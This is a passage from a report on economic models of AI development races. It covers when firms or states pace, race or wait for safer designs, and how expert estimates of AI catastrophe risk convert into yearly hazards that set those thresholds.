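Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speed. Safety, which could stand for alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero as long as the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Above that level, the hazard is positive and stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Capabilities already ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

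If the two firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep their capabilities exactly level with safety, which the paper calls *pacing*, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Development is free. For a firm's value to be finite, r must exceed α − β.

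### The lower cutoff: racing together or pacing together

Suppose both firms are on the safety boundary. For each unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth

1/[r − g(α − β)].

Racing together brings faster growth but exposes the firms to the hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ above the boundary, racing is worth

1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

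The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together.

When the hazard rises with the gap, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the boundary the same value as the rising hazard does. It is a weighted average of the hazards the firms would face as they raced, with the most weight on the early ones because firms discount the future and might not survive to face the later ones.

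Below this cutoff, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. A firm that races forever gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, since the rival can't go faster than full speed. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, the firm will leave any pacing arrangement. Above the cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, supported by strategies in which a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety slows down so the other can catch up, and both pace once they are level.

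### The upper cutoff: slowing down alone

Joint racing can remain an equilibrium above the lower cutoff, because a firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if its rival slowed down too. Suppose a leader is on the safety boundary and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader paces for a while, it avoids the hazard, but its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. Each firm would get back (1 − g)β of this only if both slowed down, because its rival would also be making less progress.

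While the leader paces alone, its profit changes at the rate gα − β. If it could continue like this indefinitely, its value would be 1/(r + β − gα). That exceeds the value of racing when

λ > (1 − g)α.

Above this upper cutoff, a leader gains by pacing briefly and then racing again, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. The two cutoffs create three regions:

- **Racing only:** the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).
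- **Racing or pacing:** it is between the two cutoffs.
- **Pacing only:** it is above (1 − g)α.

For α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. The unit can be any length, but the paper's examples use a discount rate of r = 3, which makes it 20 years for a firm that discounts at 15% a year. The cutoffs are then 2.5% and 5% a year, and a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 5%. The table applies the paper's formulas to a hazard that is constant above the safety boundary, and gives values in years of current profit.

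| Hazard above safety | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Equilibrium | Disaster within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 | Racing | 33% |
| 3% a year | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 | Either | 45% or 0% |
| 4.5% a year | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.7 | Either | 59% or 0% |
| 6% a year | 6.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 | Pacing | 0% |

In the middle region, whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival does after catching up. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 4.5% a year, and the leader is on the safety boundary with a lead equal to two years of racing. If the leader races throughout, it is worth 6.9 years of profit. If it slows down, it is worth 7.4 years when the rival also paces once they are level, but 6.8 when the rival keeps racing.

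The paper's label "pacing only" covers only *Markov perfect* equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current levels of capability and safety and must be a best reply from every possible position. Racing at all times fails this test because a firm that found itself ahead would slow down. The requirement is reasonable because real firms are rarely exactly level. But if two firms are exactly level and one is sure to race, the other would lose profit by slowing down and wouldn't reduce the hazard, which depends on the more capable firm. Two closely matched firms could still race at a high hazard if each expected the other to race.

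### Why a mild hazard can be the more dangerous one

At a hazard of 2% a year, the firms race and stay above the safety boundary. The chance of a disaster is 33% within 20 years and 63% within 50, and approaches certainty over time. At 6% a year, the firms pace and there is no disaster. Making advanced AI less dangerous, by lowering the hazard from 6% to 2%, could therefore turn a safe industry into one almost certain to end in catastrophe. In the extended version of the 2013 model, the risk also peaked at a moderate level of danger, but the reversal here is more extreme.

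The result depends on how far capability is ahead of safety when the firms start. If it is already ahead, a pause means years without growth while the hazard continues. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms facing a 6% hazard would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.7 years. The limit falls to about 2.5 years at a 4.5% hazard and about nine months at 3%. If catching up would take longer, the firms would rather race forever, even if they could decide jointly. A severe hazard therefore leads firms to become safe only if they respond early.

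The lower cutoff is always below (1 − g)r, because r must be greater than α − β. With a discount rate of 10% a year and g = ½, a hazard of 5% a year is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, whatever α and β are. This is encouraging, but the model assumes that profits grow at a steady rate forever. Leading AI companies' revenues are growing much faster than any plausible discount rate. That can't continue indefinitely, but while it does, the companies could well accept a higher hazard than the formula implies.

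Cooperation doesn't always make the firms safe, either. If r + λ is below α in the middle region, firms can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. A discount rate of 6% and a hazard of 3% would satisfy this condition in the example. Each firm accepts some risk during the other's turn because it expects large profits from its own. Both firms would prefer this agreement to pacing, but it would be more dangerous for everyone else.

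### Faster safety research and patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep level with safety give up less growth. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 2.5% and 5% a year to 1% and 2%. If the hazard grows with the gap, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The paper proves that the first effect is at least as large. But racing doesn't disappear as g approaches 1. When the hazard is proportional to the gap, that change reduces the steepness at which racing stops being an equilibrium by a little under half.

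A firm's patience matters only if the hazard rises during a race, in which case a more patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every year of racing. For a firm that discounts at 15% a year, the effective hazard is about 1.9%, which is below the lower cutoff of 2.5%, so the firm races. At a discount rate of 10%, the effective hazard is about 2.6%, just enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

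### Models that rivals can't see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but AI companies develop models internally before they release them. In an extension, a firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to generate profit and risk, only after a deployment lag L. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for a time L before its rival notices, and it keeps a lead of (1 − g)L even if the rival then races too.

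If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff but the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag L is at most a critical value, L\*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium in all these cases, so a short lag can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

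In the example, L\* is about 21 months at a hazard of 3% a year, about 5 years at 3.75% and about 12 years at 4.5%. These lags are long because the example assumes mild rivalry. If instead a year of racing nearly triples a firm's own profit and a year of its rival's racing cuts it by almost two thirds (α = 1.05 and β = 1 a year), profits still grow at 5% a year when both race, so the lower cutoff stays at 2.5%. But at a hazard of 3%, L\* falls to about four weeks, and racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 52.5% a year. AI companies that compete for the same customers are probably closer to this second case, and four weeks is a short time for them to keep a new model in-house.

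The paper suggests that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by letting evaluators from METR, an organisation that assesses advanced AI models, work inside the firm. An evaluator shortens the time a firm can cheat unnoticed, even if the public release comes much later.

Faster detection has a drawback when a halt is permanent. A companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing can't start again, and that the hazard disappears once both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of capability. In one example, a monopolist would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43 per unit of time, while two competitors might continue until it reached 0.8.

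If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. A firm that can quickly confirm its rival's halt has more reason to wait for it. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. A reversible pause should be easier to begin, since a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow.

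### Waiting for a safer version

In the pacing model, time makes a given level of capability safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds a choice between designs. Its players are two states competing for a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait, build the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or build a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 can build a version that always works and is completely safe.

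The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. If nobody ever succeeds, both get −q, which is better than losing. Apart from q, these are the payoffs of the 2013 model with 1 subtracted from each, so the enmity e is again V/(V + D).

Stafford and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use them if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more certain, but Eisenhower knew that someone down the chain of command might start a war by mistake.

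If two states at knowledge level 2 both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of losing the race, for an average loss of e/2. Building the weaker version now ends the race with probability m but causes a disaster with probability δ. Waiting is the better choice if em/2 is no more than δ. With e = 0.1 and m = 80%, the states wait, and the race causes no disaster, whenever the weaker version carries a risk of at least 4%, provided that the powerful version is no more attractive.

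A safer technology can make a disaster more likely in this model too. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version of the technology carries a fixed 5% risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of the most powerful version and find that the states' behaviour changes when that risk is about 17% and again when it is a little above 20%. The overall probabilities in the table follow from their values.

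| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both build their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 19% | The leader builds the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both build the powerful one | 10% |
| 22% | Both wait; if they draw level, both build the weaker version | 4% |

Research that cut the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16% would more than quadruple the overall chance of disaster. Even cutting it to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the overall chance slightly above 5%. These are best-case figures, because Stafford and colleagues always pick the least dangerous equilibrium. Such research is less likely to raise the overall risk between bitter rivals, because they build the powerful version even when it is very risky, so making it safer lowers the chance of disaster.

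Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the total risk, or work on making the weaker version safer. The second option looks better in their example, where cutting the weaker version's risk from 5% to 3% would lead two level states to prefer it whenever the powerful version's risk was at least 18%, rather than 21%. Withholding safety research is a more doubtful policy because nobody knows the real thresholds.

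An unequal race can be more dangerous than a close one when the laggard is capable and desperate. Outside powers might then reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against adopting either approach as a general policy and think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, lower enmity never increases the minimum risk. They report that their main results also hold with more than two players, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

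### Two firms, free safety and no outside losses

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. With n firms, if each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at rate β, profits grow at α − (n − 1)β when all the firms race. With α = 10% and β = 5% a year, three firms would gain nothing by racing together, so pacing would be better at any positive hazard. If the total effect of all rivals instead stays at β when a third firm is added, the cutoffs don't change. Adding firms doesn't make pacing harder in either calculation.

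This contrasts with the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. The results differ because in the hazard model, as in Polborn's 2025 model, a firm that moves ahead is exposed to the full added risk. The hazard model also leaves out the practical problem that a larger group of firms is more likely to include one that is unwilling to pace under any conditions. If each firm independently has a 10% chance of being unwilling, two firms are both willing 81% of the time, but five are all willing only 59% of the time.

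Firms also can't buy safety progress in the hazard model. If they could pay to raise g, pacing firms would have a commercial reason to do so, because safety limits how fast they can grow. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases each pacing firm's value by about 4%. Racing firms that face a constant hazard would gain nothing from a higher g. But a rival that doesn't pay would benefit equally, so firms would probably spend too little on safety unless they shared the cost.

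The model also assumes that everyone can see exactly where the safety boundary is and that pacing along it carries no risk. If pacing carried a small residual hazard, the lower cutoff would rise by the same amount, because the cutoff depends on how much risk the firms' care removes, as in the two-firm race at the start. A residual hazard of 1% a year, for example, would raise the cutoff from 2.5% to 3.5% a year. Pacing would also no longer be safe, since that hazard adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over 50 years.

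The firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh state that this biases the results towards racing. If firms counted any of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and the range in which both always race would shrink.

A simple extension shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose each firm loses its future profits in a disaster, plus a further amount equal to k times what the firm would be worth if it kept pacing. The lower cutoff is then divided by 1 + k. With k = 9, it falls from 2.5% to 0.25% a year, so firms whose leaders gave that much weight to their own and other people's lives could sustain pacing at a tenth of the hazard that purely profit-seeking firms would need.

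## Which probability to put in, and what follows from it

These models take the probability of disaster as an input, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the available figures are personal judgements from surveys, forecasting panels and public statements.

### Current estimates

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that other versions of the question also had medians of 5%, except one with a median of 10%.

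A more recent panel considered a narrower event with fixed dates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the AI experts' median estimates for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
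|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A modeller who uses this figure must pair it with a loss of that size. If winning is worth $2 trillion to a company and it has to pay for the whole $100 billion, D is a twentieth of V, and by the V/(V + D) rule the company would build alone at any risk below about 95%.

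The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) also defines catastrophe broadly. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The study reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

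People at the laboratories have given some of the highest figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is a lower bound on one person's estimate. MyJoyOnline reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models "low" but worries about systems that can improve themselves.

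According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, Musk gives a risk of up to 20%, and Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The article gives no time limit for any of these. People often call such a figure their "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

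### From a forecast to p_U and p_S

A forecast like Hubinger's already includes a guess about whether anybody will build a dangerous system in the next decade, and how carefully. The models need the risk for each kind of conduct separately. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the overall probability is

b[u·p_U + (1 − u)p_S],

where b is the chance that somebody builds the system in the period, and u is the chance that the winner, if there is one, developed it unsafely.

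Two forecasters can therefore agree on a 10% probability and still disagree about what matters to a firm. The table is an illustration calculated for this report. Its last row uses the two-firm race introduced at the start, but with a disaster loss of D = 9V. The rest of this section also assumes that loss unless stated otherwise.

| | Thinks precautions work | Thinks precautions barely help |
|---|---|---|
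| Chance that somebody builds the system (b) | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the winner was unsafe (u) | 80% | 50% |
| Risk if development was safe (p_S) | 2% | 9% |
| Risk if development was unsafe (p_U) | 24.5% | 11% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 10% | 10% |
| Kind of game | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma |

A firm with the beliefs in the middle column is careful whatever its rival does, because care reduces the risk by 22.5 percentage points. With the beliefs in the right-hand column, care reduces the risk by only two points, so a firm cuts corners whatever its rival does.

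Few published estimates separate the two kinds of conduct. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". This describes p_U and suggests a value above 50%, but Christiano gave no number and no matching estimate for p_S.

The audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the 2023 question that added "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, which brings it closer to p_U. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate was 50.5%. But people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed.

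In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT experts also considered a future with "pragmatic mitigations" and still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. This suggests that precautions would help with many risks, but we can't calculate the difference between p_U and p_S from a count of risks. The five also include environmental harm and unemployment, which a laboratory can do little to prevent by testing its models more carefully.

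The clearest pair of figures comes from a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supposes that three companies developing at full speed face a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to about 40% under a system of "safety cases", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses both figures as illustrative inputs and also tries a milder version, in which the probability falls from 25% to 10%.

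In the two-firm race, either pair would make a firm careful whatever its rival did. Gan's laboratories still race when the probability of catastrophe is 75%, because they lose only their own stakes if it happens, and because Gan set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to race.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% and 10% by 2100 compare slow and rapid progress, so they are not estimates of p_S and p_U. Slow progress means weaker AI as well as more time for precautions, and probably a smaller prize. If the figures were p_S and p_U, the two-firm race would be a stag hunt, and a firm would be careful if it thought its rival was at least 24% likely to be careful.

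### From a ten-year risk to a yearly hazard

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* needs a hazard rate. If a constant hazard λ produces a 10% chance of disaster over ten years, then exp(−10λ) = 0.9, so

λ = −ln(0.9)/10 ≈ 1.05% a year.

The same hazard produces a 19% chance over 20 years and 41% over 50.

Firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the growth rate of profits when both firms race. A 10% risk of catastrophe over a decade is a hazard of about 1.05% a year. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, so that g = ½, firms facing that hazard can sustain pacing only if profits under racing would grow by no more than about 2.1% a year. AI companies that race surely expect faster growth, so on this reading a 10% risk over a decade is too low to make profit-seeking firms slow down together.

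The next table converts other estimates in the same way, counting from mid-2026 to the end of the year named.

| Estimate | Constant hazard per year | Highest profit growth at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress: 5% by 2050 | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 0.3% |
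| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress: 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Gan's milder scenario: 25% in 18 months | 19% | 38% |
| AI Futures Project: 75% in 18 months | 92% | 185% |

A 10% risk by 2100 amounts to only 1.4% in the first ten years. So although Hubinger and the median expert both give a figure of 10%, Hubinger's hazard is about seven times as high, and it is for a more extreme event. The growth limits in the last two rows are only formal, because the model also requires firms to discount the future faster than their profits grow.

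These conversions treat each forecast as the hazard that firms face while they race. But a forecast also covers futures in which nobody builds the system or everybody is careful. If the relevant risk over ten years is the 24.5% calculated above instead of 10%, the growth limit rises from 2.1% to 5.6%.

Hubinger's worry about self-improving systems implies that most of the risk comes later in the decade. If all of it fell in the last three years, the hazard in each of those years would be about 3.5%, and firms that reached that point could sustain pacing with profit growth of up to 7%. But by then their capabilities might be too far ahead of safety for a pause to be worthwhile.

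Suppose instead that the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, at a rate that also gives a 10% risk over the first ten years. For a firm that discounts at 15% a year, the growth limit is then about 2.8%. This is higher than with a constant hazard because the firm takes into account that the hazard continues to rise after the tenth year.

### What a 10% risk does in each model

The table compares a 10% risk with the threshold in each model, using D = 9V in most cases. The thresholds for Roussel and colleagues' model, Tan's model, and the repeated race with a shared loss are new calculations from the formulas in earlier sections.

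| Model | Other assumptions | Safe conduct requires a risk of | Is 10% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-firm race | p_S = 2%; an unsafe firm beats a safe one 80% of the time | 5.7% if the rival is safe, 14.8% if not | If the rival is safe |
| Papenhausen | Pausing means building nothing | 10% if the rival pauses; no level is enough if it builds | Just, if the rival pauses |
| Abraham and colleagues | The slower country comes first 20% of the time | 3.3% if the rival is slow; no level is enough if it accelerates | If the rival is slow |
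| Roussel and colleagues | Equal states, winner takes all, lower uncertainty | 3.9% if the rival pauses, 15% if it races | If the rival pauses |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The prize is ten times the investment; the follower gets nothing | 9% if the rival would hold back too, 90% if it is sure to deploy | If the rival would hold back |
| Armstrong and colleagues, with a ceiling on risk | Two teams, no information, μ = 1 | 16.7% for some precautions, 20% for full ones | No |
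| Han and colleagues, short race | D = 0; speed factor 1.5 | 67% for an equilibrium, 78% under imitation | No |
| The same race with a shared loss | D = 9V; speed factor 1.5 | 6.7% for an equilibrium, 11.1% under imitation | For an equilibrium only |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms lose only future profits; g = ½; α = 10% and β = 5% a year | 22% over ten years for pacing to be possible, 39% to rule out racing | No |

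A 10% risk is not enough in any of these models to make a firm careful when it is sure its rival will be reckless, though it is often enough to keep a firm careful when its rival is careful too. A 10% risk therefore mostly supports agreements that firms can verify, and gives little reason to expect restraint without them.

The largest failure in the original repeated race comes from setting D to zero, not from the probability. Adding a catastrophe loss of nine times the prize cuts the equilibrium threshold from 67% to 6.7%, so people who disagree about whether a 10% risk is enough may actually disagree about how much the firm would lose in a catastrophe.

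The same number also means different things in different rows. It is the winner's risk in the two-firm race, the risk that acceleration adds in Abraham and colleagues' model, and the risk from a team that takes no precautions in the extended 2013 model. A p_U of 24.5%, which is compatible with a forecast of 10%, would make firms careful even against a reckless rival in the two-firm race and moratorium models. It would also lead to full precautions in the 2013 model and make pacing possible in the hazard model. In Papenhausen's game, it still wouldn't stop a player from building if that player is certain its rival will build.

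Real decisions probably change less abruptly than these thresholds suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people's unsafe choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

### When a firm is unsure of the risk

A firm may think the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. If there is only one draw, its expected payoff is the same as with a known 10% risk, because the payoff (1 − p)V − pD is linear in p, so its expected value depends only on the average p.

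This makes the choice between a survey's median and its mean important. If the players in the build-or-pause game give equal weight to every answer in the 2023 survey, they should use the mean of 16.2%. The game is then a stag hunt, and a player should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to pause. At the median of 5%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The minority of researchers with very high estimates would change the game by raising the mean, even though most of their colleagues disagree with them.

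The average probability is enough only if the firm can't learn more before it decides. With a known 10% risk and D = 9V, a lone builder has an expected payoff of zero. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and a test could reveal which. The builder would go ahead at 0% and stop at 20%, so its expected payoff before the test would be half the prize. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait for evidence, unless a rival would use the delay to win.

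When the risk accumulates, the spread of possible hazards matters even without new evidence. In the example where firms discount at 15% a year and their profits grow at 5% if both race, a hazard certain to be 3% a year makes racing worth 7.7 years of current profit and pacing worth 8, so the firms can sustain pacing.

If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 6% a year, racing is worth 10 years of profit in the first case and 6.25 in the second, for an average of about 8.1. That is more than pacing is worth, even though the average hazard is 3%. A firm can be destroyed only once, so raising the hazard from 3% to 6% lowers the value of racing by less than removing the hazard would raise it. The uncertain hazard therefore has the same effect as a known hazard of about 2.3% a year, which is below the 2.5% cutoff. Profit-seeking firms could race because they are unsure of the hazard, but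 pace if they knew it was 3%. They would be less willing to race under this uncertainty if they also counted a large loss beyond their profits.

### When developers disagree

So far all firms have shared the same estimate. If they disagree, their average estimate no longer predicts what they do. Suppose one player in the build-or-pause game believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 5%. Their average of 12.5% is above the 10% threshold, but the less worried player will build even if its rival pauses. The more worried player expects this and builds too, because that is its best reply to a rival that builds. A mutual pause can therefore last only if even the least worried player's estimate is above the threshold.

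Disagreements can be far larger than this. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. If these were the players' estimates of p_U, the concerned player would accept a mutual pause if a disaster was at least four times as bad as winning was good. The sceptical player would accept one only if a disaster was more than 800 times as bad.

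Adding firms makes agreement less likely. No more than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave an answer above 5%. If the leaders of five companies held views drawn at random from that survey, the chance that all five put the probability above 5% would be at most about 3%. Real leaders are not a random sample, and several have publicly given higher figures. But one sceptic among them would still prevent a voluntary pause.

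Verification can't solve this problem, because the less worried player would want to build even if it could see that its rival had stopped. A payment that it would forfeit by building might persuade it to pause. In the example with estimates of 20% and 5%, building alone is worth 0.5 of the prize to the less worried player, so the payment would have to be at least 0.5. The more worried player expects to lose 1.8 if both build, so it would gain from making such a payment. Rival companies might find this deal hard to arrange, because competition law could prevent it and the less worried company could demand more by pretending to be even less worried.

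Language models' answers vary much less than people's. When Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 question in November 2026, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent and probably echo published surveys. Companies that relied on such models for advice might come to agree with each other without knowing any more about the risk.

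Jensen and colleagues study which developer a government should help when two of them differ in their attitude to disaster. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to A, the productivity of safety work. A developer who believes that A is high thinks safety takes little computing power. If one developer believes that a given effort leaves a 10% risk, a rival who believes that A is twice as high will put the risk at 5.3%.

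The intuitive policy is to give cheaper computing power to the developer who thinks safety is expensive. Jensen and colleagues find that this is the safer choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart. When their beliefs are closer, helping the less worried developer can be better. If each developer carries its own independent risk, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that the intuitive policy is safer.

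The result is different again if the developers agree about the cost of safety but disagree about D, how bad a disaster would be. It is then often better to help the developer with the lower D, who gives up more safety under competitive pressure and responds more when cheaper computing power relieves that pressure.

Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, so there may be exceptions. They also assume that each developer knows what the other believes. A government would have to rely on what companies say, and a company would have a reason to sound worried, or unworried, if doing so could get it cheaper computing power.
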